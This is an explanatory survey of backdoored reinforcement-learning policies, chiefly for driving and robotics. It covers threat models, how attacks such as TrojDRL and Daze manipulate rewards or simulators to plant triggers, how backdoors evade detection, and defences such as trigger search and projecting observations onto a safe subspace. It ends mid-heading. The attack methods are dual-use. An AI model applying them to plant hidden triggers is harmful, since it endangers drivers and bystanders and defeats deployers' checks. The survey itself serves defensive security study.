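# Backdoored policies from bought models and compromised training: who the attacker is and what a defender can assume

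## What a backdoored policy is and what a threat model must state

A policy is the learned rule that a driving system, a robot or a software agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately put into a model and that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a sticker, an object or a phrase. Without it, a backdoored policy performs about as well as a clean one, and ordinary testing finds nothing unusual. Researchers first built backdoors into image classifiers. TrojDRL, a 2020 attack on programs that play Atari video games, was among the first backdoor attacks on policies. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) extended these attacks to simulated driving, robot navigation and stock trading.

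Whether such an attack should worry a particular carmaker depends on who could carry it out and what the carmaker could do to detect it. Security researchers state these assumptions in a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what the defender has available. A defence that works under one threat model can be useless under another.

### Reinforcement learning at a stop sign

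Most of the research on backdoored policies concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to increase a numerical score. For example, a policy might drive a car towards a junction with a stop sign. At each time step, the policy receives a state, which consists of the camera images, the car's speed and its position on the road. It outputs an action, which is a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake. The car moves, and the training software gives a reward, a single number for how well that step went. In *PerlAD* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for driving policies, the reward has separate terms for collisions, lane-keeping, progress and distance.

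Training does not aim for the highest reward at each step. It aims for the highest return, the sum of rewards over a whole drive, with later rewards counting for less. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, give the standard formula for the expected return of a policy π:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right], \quad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much weight later rewards get. 𝔼 is the average over the chance events of many drives.

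To see how γ changes the best policy, suppose, with invented numbers, that progress earns 1 point per second and a collision loses 100. Stopping at the sign forgoes three seconds of progress, while driving through carries a one-in-ten chance of a collision in the third second. With γ at 0.95, stopping forgoes 1 + 0.95 + 0.95², or about 2.9 points, and driving through loses an expected 0.1 × 100 × 0.95², or about 9 points, so the best policy stops. With γ at 0.2, the losses are 1.24 and 0.4 points, so the best policy runs the sign, because the penalty for a crash two seconds away is discounted to 4% of its full value.

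The value of a state, written V, is the expected return from that state onwards when following a given policy.

Reinforcement learning usually comes late in developing a driving policy. According to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), developers first train a competent base policy by other means and then refine it with rewards. These rewards may come from fixed rules, other trained networks or a world model (a network that predicts what happens next and can stand in for a simulator). Someone could interfere at any of these stages.

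### The two aims of a backdoor

An attacker who can edit the rewards could add a 20-point bonus for driving through whenever the stop sign has a certain sticker on it. The bonus is larger than the expected collision penalty of 9 points, so the policy with the highest return now stops at every plain sign and drives through every stickered one, and the training algorithm learns it by working as designed on falsified rewards.

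Rathbun and colleagues state the attacker's two aims as a pair of optimisation problems. Call the honest driving task M. The attacker turns it into an altered task M′, and training on M′ produces a backdoored policy π⁺, where training on M would have produced an honest policy π. The function δ adds the trigger to a state, and a⁺ is the action that the attacker wants. The first aim is attack success:

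$$\max_{M'} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\pi^{+}(\delta(s), a^{+})\right]$$

In words: over all states s, make the probability of the chosen action as high as possible once the trigger is present, whatever the consequences. The second aim is stealth:

$$\min_{M'} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|V^{M}_{\pi^{+}}(s) - V^{M}_{\pi}(s)\right|\,\right]$$

On the honest task, with no trigger about, the backdoored policy should be worth as nearly as possible what the honest one is worth.

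Both formulas have alternatives. Steering angles are continuous, so the probability of choosing one exact angle means little. *UNIDOOR* (2025) instead defines the first aim by distance, so the triggered action should be as close as possible to the target. It also defines stealth more strictly. When no trigger is present, it requires the policy's sequence of decisions to be indistinguishable from an honest policy's, whereas Rathbun and colleagues require only equal value. Two policies can take different routes across a city and get the same score, so a deployer who compares average scores is checking only the weaker condition, which a backdoored policy is designed to meet.

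For a trigger that occupies part of an image, Vyas, Caron and colleagues write the altered state as

$$\tilde{s} = (1 - m) \circ s + m \circ \Delta$$

The mask m is 1 at the pixels that the sticker covers and 0 elsewhere, Δ holds the sticker's pixel values, and the circle means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formula replaces the covered pixels with the sticker's pixels. Not every trigger fits this formula. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) lists triggers that are sequences of observations over time, and others that are series of moves by an opponent in a two-player game. *PNAct* (2025) gives the example of a red sports car in a video.

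Whatever its form, the trigger has to be rare in normal use for the attack to be effective, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST. A common trigger would degrade everyday performance and alert users. A rare trigger is also hard to find by testing, even with many tests. If a trigger turns up by chance in one drive out of 100,000, a deployer who runs 1,000 test drives has about a 1% chance of encountering it.

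Several other problems are easy to confuse with backdoors. Ordinary poisoning of training data lowers a model's overall performance. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) points out that this damage is often evident at once, whereas a backdoor is nearly undetectable until the trigger appears. An adversarial example is an input that someone alters at deployment to make a model misbehave, and it requires no earlier tampering with the model. Malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware that can run when a computer loads the file. A backdoor is instead in the weights, the numbers inside the network that training sets, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that conventional scanning of model files is not enough to find it.

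### Why a policy is harder to check than a classifier

Anyone with the picture can see that an image classifier is wrong when it labels a stop sign as a speed limit, but a policy's actions seldom come with a correct answer attached. A car that brakes hard on an empty road may have a fault, or its cameras may have picked up a ball rolling out between parked cars. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes driving quality as a trade-off among avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable surface, comfort and progress, which depends heavily on context and on what happens over a long stretch of road. Two good drivers will often do different things at the same junction. A defender therefore cannot identify the wrong actions just by reading through a log.

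The delay between trigger and harm makes this worse. A classifier's error is complete when it happens, but a policy's action changes which states come next, so the harm may come many steps later. A triggered policy might move the car into the left lane, which is harmless until the next exit. If the trigger is gone by then, an investigator who studies the camera images from the seconds before the crash won't find the sticker. Rathbun and colleagues mention an earlier attack on recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, in which the backdoor still worked after the trigger had left the policy's view.

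### Who trains, who deploys and who drives

In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) say the risk of a backdoor arises when one party trains the policy and another deploys it, or when a single organisation does both but somebody has compromised its training pipeline.

The first situation is now ordinary commerce in the car industry. Popa (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars* that the London company Wayve signed an agreement in September 2026 to put its AI Driver into Mercedes-Benz production cars within two years. Wayve is the trainer, and Mercedes-Benz is the deployer, which puts the policy to use. The person in the driving seat is the end user, who relies on the policy but remains responsible for the car because the product is driving assistance, not autonomy.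 Nvidia and Microsoft are also involved, since Wayve trains on Nvidia infrastructure hosted on Microsoft's cloud (Popa, 2026). Popa's report doesn't suggest any attack. The deal matters here because the trainer, deployer and end user hold very different things. For example, Wayve has the data, the rewards and the training machines, while the car's owner has only the car.

A deployer may also do some of the training. Business Chief's *What Wayve's $8.6B Valuation Tells Automotive Leaders* reports that Wayve gives carmakers tools to customise the driving model for particular vehicles and brands, which may involve further training. One trainer can also supply many deployers. Musa (2026), in *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles*, counts the Mercedes-Benz agreement as Wayve's third production deal for consumer cars in nine months. If several carmakers build on a common base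 model, a single backdoor in it could reach all their cars.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) illustrates the second arrangement. The carmaker refines a driving policy with reinforcement learning inside a world model, which supplies both the next state and the reward. No outside supplier hands over a finished policy, but the organisation still has to trust its data, simulator, code, machines and staff. Clean training at the end also does not guarantee a policy free of backdoors. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in experiments on language models that benign reinforcement learning could strengthen a backdoor planted at an earlier stage.

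The attacker may be any of these parties or none of them. The trainer may be malicious, or an honest trainer may employ a malicious engineer or use a software library that a stranger has corrupted. The deployer would receive much the same file in each case. Vyas, Caron and colleagues suggest looking for the "point of infection", the earliest stage at which the compromise entered. The stage matters because retraining from scratch removes a backdoor that somebody added by tampering with the weights after training, but if the backdoor came from a library that the training code calls, retraining with the same library puts it back.

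### The questions to ask of every case

A usable threat model includes answers to eight questions, four about the attacker and four about the defender. The right-hand column gives the answers for one version of the stop-sign attack, in which the attacker works for the trainer and the defender is the carmaker.

| | Question | The stickered stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | What is the aim? | The car runs stickered signs and stops at all others |
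| Attacker | What access is there during training? | Can add stickers to simulated signs and change the reward |
| Attacker | What access is there at deployment, to show the trigger? | Can put a sticker on a real sign |
| Attacker | What does the attacker know? | The simulator and the reward, perhaps not the network's design |
| Defender | Are the weights available? | The carmaker may hold them, or only a sealed product |
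| Defender | Is the training data available? | It may stay with the trainer |
| Defender | Is there a clean environment? | Only if a test track or simulator is certain to be free of the sticker |
| Defender | How much computing power is there? | Enough to test the policy, perhaps not to train a new one |

Published attacks differ most in the access they assume during training. Rathbun and colleagues assume an intruder on the training machine who can read everything and alter a small share of the observations and rewards. The attacker in *UNIDOOR* can edit the replay buffer, which stores the past experience the policy learns from. One attack by Vyas, Caron and colleagues requires no access to training and changes the weights of a finished policy.

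Claims of "limited access" therefore need checking. *Fox in the Henhouse* objects that earlier work making this claim limited only what the attacker could do at deployment, and left the attacker in full control of the victim's training. That assumption fits a contractor who does all the training, but not an outsider who can access only one dataset.

The attacker's access at deployment gets less attention than access during training but can matter as much. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training data and test data. The training data requirement has exceptions, some of which their taxonomy notes, such as an attacker who controls the source code. The test data requirement is harder to avoid, because a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears and someone has to place that trigger, for example by putting a sticker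 on a road sign. An attacker with no access to the road could choose a trigger that occurs naturally, such as unusual weather, but would not control when and where the car misbehaves.

An attacker's knowledge is separate from their access. In *TooBadRL* (2025), the attacker knows the environment well, including how states change in response to actions, but does not know the details of the training algorithm or the final weights. An engineer working for the trainer would know all of this. A deployer can rarely tell which kind of attacker it faces, so the cautious assumption is that the attacker knows as much as the engineer.

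Of the resources a threat model can grant the defender, a clean environment is the easiest to assume but the hardest to secure in practice. The defender must be able to run the policy there and be sure that no trigger is present, without knowing what the trigger is. A carmaker might clear a test track of stickers but leave a red sports car parked beside it, which could be the trigger. A simulator supplied by the trainer may already contain the trigger. Assuming ample computing power is also difficult, because companies often buy a policy to avoid the cost of training one, and a defence that amounts to retraining makes them pay it anyway. A carmaker might be able to afford that, but a car's owner could not.

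## A contractor who trains the policy

The worry about outsourced training began with image classifiers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who sends a network design to an outside trainer and accepts the trained weights if they are accurate enough on images the trainer has never seen. A dishonest trainer can pass that test with a backdoored network. Gu and colleagues built road-sign detectors that classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the signs had a small sticker on them. On ordinary images, the detectors' average accuracy stayed within three percentage points of that of a detector without the backdoor. One detector also misclassified a real stop sign near their office after they stuck a yellow Post-it note on it.

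### How TrojDRL puts a backdoor into a policy

Gu and colleagues backdoored a classifier by adding stickered images with false labels to its training set. Reinforcement learning has no labels, so an attacker has to manipulate the rewards instead. *TrojDRL*, by Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, describes two attackers who could do this.

The strong attacker is a training provider, such as a cloud company. During training, this attacker can change the state the policy receives, the action it takes and the reward it gets. The weak attacker controls only the environment, for example by hacking the simulator. In this case, the client trains on its own trusted machines and may be watching, so the attacker can change states and rewards but not actions.

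Both attackers use the same trigger, a grey square of 3 by 3 pixels in the top left corner of an Atari game screen, where nothing relevant to play happens. When the square is on the screen, the attacker sets the reward to the maximum, +1, if the policy takes the attacker's target action, and to the minimum, −1, if it takes any other action. The strong attacker makes sure both cases occur by overriding the policy's choice, switching between the target action and some other action. The weak attacker lets the policy choose and sets the reward accordingly.

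The −1 is necessary because of how the training algorithm learns. It adjusts the policy according to the advantage of each action:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the average over the actions the policy might take there. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose, ignoring later rewards, that half the actions in triggered states are the target action. The average reward is then 0, so the target action has an advantage of +1 and every other action has an advantage of −1. If the attacker gave only rewards of +1, the average would rise to +1 and the target action would have an advantage of 0. Kiourti and colleagues tried this in Breakout, a game of breaking bricks with a ball and paddle, and the attack failed.

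An attacker who only wants the policy to play badly can use the same effect. In this "untargeted" version, whenever the trigger is present, the attacker replaces the policy's action with a random one and sets the reward to +1. The policy learns that any action is good enough in a triggered state, and acts almost at random there.

The attack's success also depends on when the poisoned states appear in training. Kiourti and colleagues spread them evenly and needed only 20,000 out of 80 million, or 0.025%, for a targeted attack. In Breakout, the attack failed when they put all 20,000 at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. It also failed with 1 million poisoned states. They warn that too much poisoning can damage ordinary play. Untargeted attacks needed between 80,000 and 320,000 poisoned states, depending on the game.

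### What TrojDRL achieved, and what happened when others ran it

Kiourti and colleagues used three measures. The performance gap compares the backdoored policy's score with an honest policy's. The percentage of target actions is how often the policy does what the attacker wants when the trigger is present. Time to failure is the number of consecutive states that must contain the trigger before the policy loses a life. They also required the trigger to have little effect on an honest policy, because otherwise the harm might come from a weakness that every policy shares.

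In all five Atari games reported, targeted policies took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present. Backdoored policies also lost a life much sooner than honest policies shown the same trigger. In Breakout, a backdoored policy lasted about 20 triggered states, roughly the number between one hit of the ball and the next. Untargeted attacks were about as damaging as targeted ones.

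The attack succeeded even when the attacker could tamper only with what the environment returned. A client who trains in-house as a precaution but buys the environment from someone else can therefore still be vulnerable.

Later results are more mixed. When Vyas and colleagues ran TrojDRL on six Atari games, the policy took the target action with the trigger present about 99% of the time in Pong and Seaquest and always in Beam Rider, but only 27% of the time in Breakout and Space Invaders and 33% in Qbert. The attack was also less stealthy than the original results suggest. Without the trigger, the backdoored policies scored only 78% as much as a policy without a backdoor in Qbert and 76% as much in Seaquest. The trigger still did harm where the target action was uncommon, cutting the average score in Breakout by 53%.

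Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, got much higher figures, including 98.5% in Breakout and 88% in Qbert, but they poisoned 0.3% of steps, twelve times the share in the original experiments. They also adapted TrojDRL to three simulated robot-control tasks with continuous actions, where it reached only 20% to 66%. In two of those tasks, the policy lost more than half its ordinary performance, which a client would surely notice. The 0.025% figure is therefore best treated as what was enough in one set of Atari experiments, and a carmaker can't use it to estimate how much poisoning a driving policy would need.

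### Tampering with the environment without touching the rewards

TrojDRL's weak attacker has to set rewards, and many simulators don't let it. Widely used robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet receive an action and return the next state, and the client's code calculates the reward. TrojDRL would fail against such a client, as would later attacks that adapt the false reward to each state.

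Rathbun and colleagues found a way around this with an attack called Daze, in which a malicious simulator punishes the policy for ignoring the trigger. If the trigger appears and the policy doesn't take the target action, the simulator replaces the policy's commands with random ones for a few steps. Random actions nearly always do badly at a useful task, so the client's unaltered reward code gives low scores. Taking the target action avoids this penalty, so the policy with the highest return takes that action when the trigger appears and otherwise does its job well. They prove this under the assumption that acting at random is never the best strategy, which holds for almost any task that a client would pay for.

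In the three robot-control tasks where TrojDRL struggled, Daze added the trigger to 1% of states, and the resulting policies took the target action in 92% to 99% of triggered states. Without the trigger, their performance was close to that of policies trained without a backdoor.

The backdoors also worked on physical robots, which Rathbun and colleagues believe is a first for reinforcement learning. They trained policies in simulation and moved them to real machines with depth cameras. With the trigger present, a small wheeled robot accelerated through an intersection and hit another robot, and a robot carrying a ball to a table turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. The success rates for these two tasks, 92% and 93%, come from simulation. The evidence for the physical robots consists of recordings of individual runs, which show that the transfer is possible but not how reliable it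 is.

### What a real contractor could change

Kiourti and colleagues don't let either attacker change the learning algorithm or the architecture (the layout of the networks). They set this limit so that the backdoored policy can still perform like a normal one when no trigger is present.

The limit is realistic for the weak attacker, because a company that supplies a simulator doesn't control the client's training code. It is much less realistic for the strong attacker, because a contractor who runs the whole training process can change the algorithm, train for longer, or make several attempts and deliver only the best one. Gu and colleagues allowed for this in 2017. Their trainer could change the training procedure in any way and even set the weights by hand, but had to use the architecture the user specified. A carmaker buying a finished driving policy might not even specify the architecture.

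TrojDRL's strong attacker is therefore weaker than a real contractor, and TrojDRL's poor results in some later experiments should not reassure a client. Any contractor could also edit the weights just before delivery. Vyas and colleagues' attack of this kind produced the target action at least 99% of the time in all six games, including the three where TrojDRL produced it a third of the time or less.

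### A trigger made of an opponent's moves

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the user either outsources training to a malicious developer or downloads a policy from one. The developer can "arbitrarily deviate from the normal training procedure". The user can notice suspicious structure in the program but can't find a backdoor hidden in the weights. Researchers still often start from these assumptions. For example, *PNAct*, published four years later, assumes much the same user.

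Wang and colleagues were more cautious about what the attacker can do at deployment. TrojDRL's attacker puts a square directly into the policy's observations, which is easy in an Atari game and hard on a road. As they point out, an attacker can drive a car into another car's camera view but can't make a landmark disappear. They therefore studied games between two simulated bodies, in which the trigger is a short sequence of moves by the opponent. (The opponent in their work only activates the backdoor. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, an opponent plants one during training.)

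The developer starts with two policies, one that tries to win and one that tries to lose as quickly as possible. The developer then trains a single network to imitate both, so that the switch between them exists only in the weights. If the program switched with an explicit "if triggered" instruction, a user who read the code would see it. The network has a memory because the trigger is brief and the victim must keep losing after it ends. That memory fades, so the losing policy has to be fast. It lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than a policy that stood still.

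In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues used the opponent standing still for a short time as the trigger, because it would not attract attention. They played 1,000 games in each of four settings. Two were versions of Run to Goal, a race to opposite finish lines, one with four-legged "ants" and the other with humanoid bodies. The others were You Shall Not Pass, which sets a runner against a blocker, and Sumo, a wrestling match. The table gives the share of games that each policy won.

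| Game | Honest policy | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger shown | Fall caused by trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% | 26.1 points |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% | 37.2 points |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% | 32.9 points |
| Sumo | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% | 17.2 points |

Wang and colleagues summarise these results as a drop of 17% to 37%, measured in percentage points. The triggered policy lost between 52% and 79% of the games it would otherwise have won.

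When the trigger made the victim win less often, the attacker did not always win more often. Wang and colleagues write that the victim's losses rose by between 4% and 33%, but their figures for humanoid Run to Goal show losses falling from 52.2% to 20.8% while ties rose from 0.7% to 69.3%. An attacker who used the trigger in that game would have won less often than without it, which would suit a saboteur but not someone hoping to profit by winning.

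The Sumo results also show a weakness in the attack's stealth. Even without the trigger, the backdoored policy's win rate was 7.4 percentage points lower than an honest policy's, a larger gap than chance would normally produce over 1,000 games. A client could detect this gap by comparing the two policies, but many clients outsource training because they have no honest policy to compare against.

The developer can also choose how much of the training data to poison. In the ant race, the triggered policy still won 44.2% of its games when 10% of the training data was poisoned, and 26.0% when 40% was. These shares are hundreds of times larger than the 0.025% in TrojDRL. An attacker could hardly hide that much poisoning from a client who was watching, but a contractor who produces all the training data doesn't need to hide it.

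Yu and Liu (2022), in *Don't Watch Me*, applied a similar idea to driving. Their attacker drives an ordinary car near the victim and activates the backdoor with a particular short sequence of positions and movements. The victim's policy takes as input the relative position, speed and heading of nearby vehicles, and chooses whether to turn left, turn right, cruise, speed up or slow down. Yu and Liu report that the attack succeeded more than 98.5% of the time and changed ordinary performance by no more than 3.1%. These results are simulated, but the attacker's access at deployment is realistic, since anyone with a car can drive near another one.

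### Searching for the opponent's trigger

A natural first defence is to fine-tune the policy by training it further on normal games. Wang and colleagues did this with 1,000 games. In three of the four settings, the triggered policy's share of wins rose by 7 to 15 percentage points, and in humanoid Run to Goal it fell by 5. Another 500 rounds of training made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the trigger seldom appears in normal play, so fine-tuning does little to change the network's response to it.

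*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead searches for the trigger. Its defender has no access to the original training process and does not need to see the weights to detect a backdoor. The defender must be able to run the policy in its environment, choose the opponent's moves and see the policy's rewards.

The defender trains a new opponent whose reward is the negative of the suspect policy's reward, so the opponent learns moves that make the suspect do badly. A strong opponent could also do this by playing well, without triggering a backdoor. To separate the two cases, the opponent acts for only 10 steps (40 for ants) and then stops for 50 steps while the defender watches. A healthy policy should do well against an opponent that has stopped moving, but a triggered one keeps failing. The sign of a backdoor is falling over for humanoids and an unusually low total reward for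 ants.

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean policies in each game. They identified every backdoored policy, with no false alarms, by repeating the search from many random starting conditions. With a single starting condition, accuracy fell to about 80% in three of the games. They say three starting conditions are enough, but this seems optimistic for the ants, where they report that as few as 11.6% of searches succeeded. If each search were independent, three searches would find the trigger only about 31% of the time, so a cautious defender would run many more.

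A full search took about six hours on one gaming graphics card and usually found a first trigger within two and a half hours. The triggers it finds may differ from the attacker's, but they are close enough to set off the same failure. Guo and colleagues then retrained the policy on games containing these triggers, replacing the bad actions with better ones. The repaired policies had a win rate at least 3% higher than fine-tuned ones. Retraining requires the weights, so a client with only a sealed product could detect the backdoor but not repair it.

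An attacker who knows about the defence can evade it. Guo and colleagues showed this by making the triggered policy fail more slowly, so its rewards did not fall far enough to raise an alarm. The attack went undetected in all four games, but its effectiveness dropped by more than 19.6%, and in three of the games the triggered policy failed about as often as an untriggered one. They conclude that an attacker would have little incentive to use it.

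That conclusion depends on the attacker wanting the policy to fail. The defender searches for low rewards, but not every harmful behaviour has a low reward. A car that took a slightly longer route past a particular shop would lose very little reward, so the defender would probably notice nothing unusual. The ant test also has a narrower problem, because Guo and colleagues set its alarm threshold by recording how the suspect policy does against a motionless opponent. A motionless opponent was the trigger in the original attack, so a defender using this method could mistake triggered behaviour for normal behaviour. Guo and colleagues mostly avoid this by giving their test policies random triggers.

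### What the client can check

A client who outsources all the training can run the policy on its own tests and read the program around the network. The attacks by Gu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues are designed to pass these checks. The client can't see which states and rewards the contractor used unless the contractor hands over logs, which a dishonest contractor could edit. The client therefore can't rely on defences that look for poisoned examples in the training data. It could write TrojDRL's limits into the contract, forbidding any change to the algorithm or architecture. It could confirm the architecture on delivery, but it couldn't tell from the weights which algorithm had produced them.

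A client with a suitable environment can also run a search like that of Guo and colleagues. For a driving policy, the client would need a traffic simulator in which it controls the other cars and can score the policy's driving. If the contractor kept the original rewards secret, the client could write its own scoring rules based on collisions and progress. But the search covers only triggers that consist of another participant's moves, so it would not find a sticker on a stop sign. Yu and Liu argue that their driving trigger would also be hard to find this way, because the pattern is spread over a series of observations.

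A client who trains in-house, in an environment from an outside supplier, can check much more because it can record every state and reward. If it knows how rewards should be calculated, it can recalculate each one and look for mismatches, which would expose TrojDRL's false rewards of +1 and −1. Inspecting states by eye is much less effective. At a poisoning rate of 0.025%, a random sample of 10,000 screens would contain two or three with the grey square, and the reviewer would have to recognise the square as suspicious.

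Recalculating rewards would not expose Daze, because the rewards are genuine. The client would have to notice that the simulator sometimes fails to carry out the policy's commands. Rathbun and colleagues warn that this is hard to distinguish from domain randomisation, a standard technique in which developers vary a simulator at random so that policies cope better with the real world. Defences that compare a policy's observations with clean data don't help either, because the client's only source of data is the tampered simulator. Rathbun and colleagues know of no defence that applies directly. For now they recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code the client can inspect, though they acknowledge that inspection can miss tampering.

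## A driving policy downloaded from an untrusted provider

Someone who downloads a finished policy, unlike a client who hires a contractor, may not know who trained it and may be unable to sue if it turns out to be backdoored. In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) expected such downloads to become common because, increasingly, only large corporations and nation states could afford training. In their scenario, a user downloads a driving policy, can't afford to retrain it, and needs a way to use it safely.

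Carmakers can now do something close to this. NVIDIA publishes the weights of its Alpamayo driving models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, under a licence that allows commercial use. It says they have been downloaded more than 500,000 times. NVIDIA expects developers to train the models further, or to use the largest one as a teacher for smaller models that run in the car, so few would use the downloaded model in a car unchanged, as Bharti and colleagues' user does. The untrusted provider need not be NVIDIA, because the licence also lets anyone modify the models and redistribute the result. A carmaker could therefore end up with a copy that a stranger has altered.

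### What the attacker publishes and what the attacker keeps

In Bharti and colleagues' threat model, the attacker prepares a backdoor policy, π†, and a trigger function, f. The attacker publishes π† and keeps f, which determines what to add to the policy's observations at each moment.

The definition of π† starts from an optimal policy, π\*. Driving with π\* in a normal environment visits some states often and others never. The discounted state occupancy measures how often:

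$$d(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s \mid \pi^*)$$

This is the probability of being in state s, averaged over a whole drive, with earlier steps counting for more. The states that clean driving can reach form a set T, the support of this distribution. A backdoor policy satisfies

$$\pi^{\dagger}(s) = \pi^*(s) \quad \text{for every } s \in T$$

The attacker can choose almost any behaviour outside T, but a user who tests π† in a clean environment will see an optimal policy, however long the tests last. This is a stricter standard of stealth than the equal average score that Rathbun and colleagues require.

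Each state is a list of D numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel, so it can be treated as a point in D-dimensional space. A trigger moves that point. At every time step, the following happens:

1. The environment is in its true state, s_t.
2. The attacker looks at all the states so far and chooses a displacement, f(s_0, …, s_t), which may be zero.
3. The policy receives the displaced state, s_t + f(s_0, …, s_t), and chooses an action.
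4. The environment pays a reward and moves to its next state, and both depend on that action and on the true state.

The sticker changes the camera image but not the road. It fits this scheme because the displacement is the sticker's pixel values minus the values it covers. An opponent's moves do not fit because they also change the true state, which is why Bharti and colleagues say that Wang and colleagues' attack is a different setting.

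Bharti and colleagues assume a strong attacker, who can watch the whole drive and choose the worst moment to act. They also make three assumptions that favor the defender. The mildest is that clean states stay within a limited range in the directions that clean driving rarely uses, and that extreme states are very rare.

They also assume that the policy changes smoothly:

$$\lVert \pi^{\dagger}(s) - \pi^{\dagger}(s') \rVert_1 \le L \, \lVert s - s' \rVert_2$$

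The left side is the total difference between the action probabilities in two states, and the right side is a constant, L, times the distance between the states. If L is small, a tiny change in the image can't make the policy switch from braking to accelerating.

The remaining assumption restricts the trigger, and the whole defence depends on it. A direction in state space is a fixed combination of the D numbers, such as "every pixel gets brighter together". The covariance matrix of the clean states, Σ, gives D perpendicular directions, ordered from largest to smallest by λ, the variance of the clean states along each direction. The first d directions span what Bharti and colleagues call the safe subspace, E. The others span its complement, E⊥, where clean states vary little or not at all. The attacker may displace observations only within E⊥, and the displaced states must not be too large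 on average. Bharti and colleagues call this a subspace trigger. For example, if one of a car's sensor channels always read zero in normal driving, a non-zero reading on that channel would be a subspace trigger.

### A triggered step that earns a reward

Bharti and colleagues illustrate the attack with a small example in which each state is a point on a plane. All the clean states lie on the horizontal axis, which is the safe subspace, and the vertical direction is E⊥. The agent starts at a point F and can go left or right. Going right earns 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. Going left earns nothing immediately but leads to a return of γ/(1 − γ), the same as earning 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, that return is 0.99/0.01 = 99, so the optimal policy goes left.

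Another point, B, lies directly above F. Clean driving never reaches B, so the attacker can make the policy go right at B without any clean test revealing it. When the agent starts at F, the attacker adds an upward displacement to the observation, so the policy observes B and goes right. That single triggered step earns an immediate reward of 1 and forfeits a return of 99. The agent can't go back, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything more.

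A monitor that looked for sudden drops in reward would miss this attack, since the triggered step pays more than the correct one.

In this example, the smoothness assumption also sets a minimum distance between B and F. The probability of going left falls from 1 to 0 and the probability of going right rises from 0 to 1, a total change of 2, so B must be at least 2/L away from F. An attacker who wants a small, inconspicuous trigger therefore needs a policy with a large L.

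### Projecting observations onto the safe subspace

The defence leaves the policy as it is and cleans its inputs, so the user needs neither the weights nor the means to retrain. Bharti and colleagues call this sanitisation. It has four steps:

1. Run the downloaded policy for n episodes in a clean environment and keep one state from each.
2. Calculate the covariance matrix of these states, and from it the directions in which they vary and the variance along each.
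3. Keep the d directions with the most variance. They span E_n, an estimate of the true safe subspace.
4. During real use, replace every observation with its projection onto E_n, which is the nearest point in that subspace, and give the result to the policy.

In the example above, projection sets the vertical coordinate to zero. B becomes F again, and the policy goes left.

Bharti and colleagues prove a limit on how much return the user can lose. Let V\* be the optimal return in a clean environment and V_san the return of the sanitised policy while the attacker is using triggers. Then, with probability at least 1 − p,

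$$V^* - V_{\text{san}} \;\le\; \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i} \;+\; \varepsilon$$

provided that the number of clean samples is at least

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{C\, d\, B^2 L^2 K^4 \lVert\Sigma\rVert^2}{g^2\,(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}\left(D + \log\frac{2}{p}\right)$$

Here ε is an error the user chooses, B limits the average size of the displaced states, and K describes how rare extreme states are. ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and g is the gap in variance between the last direction kept and the first one discarded. C is a fixed constant.

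The square-root term accounts for the loss from discarding information. Clean states usually vary a little in the discarded directions, and more data can't recover what the projection removes. If they don't vary there, this term is zero. The ε term comes from estimating the safe subspace with a limited number of samples.

The proof splits the loss into three parts:

- the loss from projecting onto the true safe subspace when there is no trigger;
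- the extra loss that triggers cause to a policy that projects onto the true safe subspace;
- the loss from using the estimated subspace instead of the true one.

The trigger part is exactly zero. Projection is linear, so the projection of a sum is the sum of the projections, and a trigger in E⊥ has no component in E:

$$\text{Proj}_E(s + f) = \text{Proj}_E(s) + \text{Proj}_E(f) = \text{Proj}_E(s)$$

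The policy receives the same input with or without the trigger, so it takes the same actions and earns the same return. This holds for every trigger in E⊥, no matter when the attacker uses it, so the user doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like.

The square-root term comes from the no-trigger part. Discarding the low-variance directions moves a typical clean state by about the square root of their total variance, and smoothness limits the resulting change in action probabilities to L times that distance. A wrong action can reduce the return by up to 1/(1 − γ), all that remains, and about 1/(1 − γ) steps count towards the total, which gives the factor L/(1 − γ)².

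### How the cost grows

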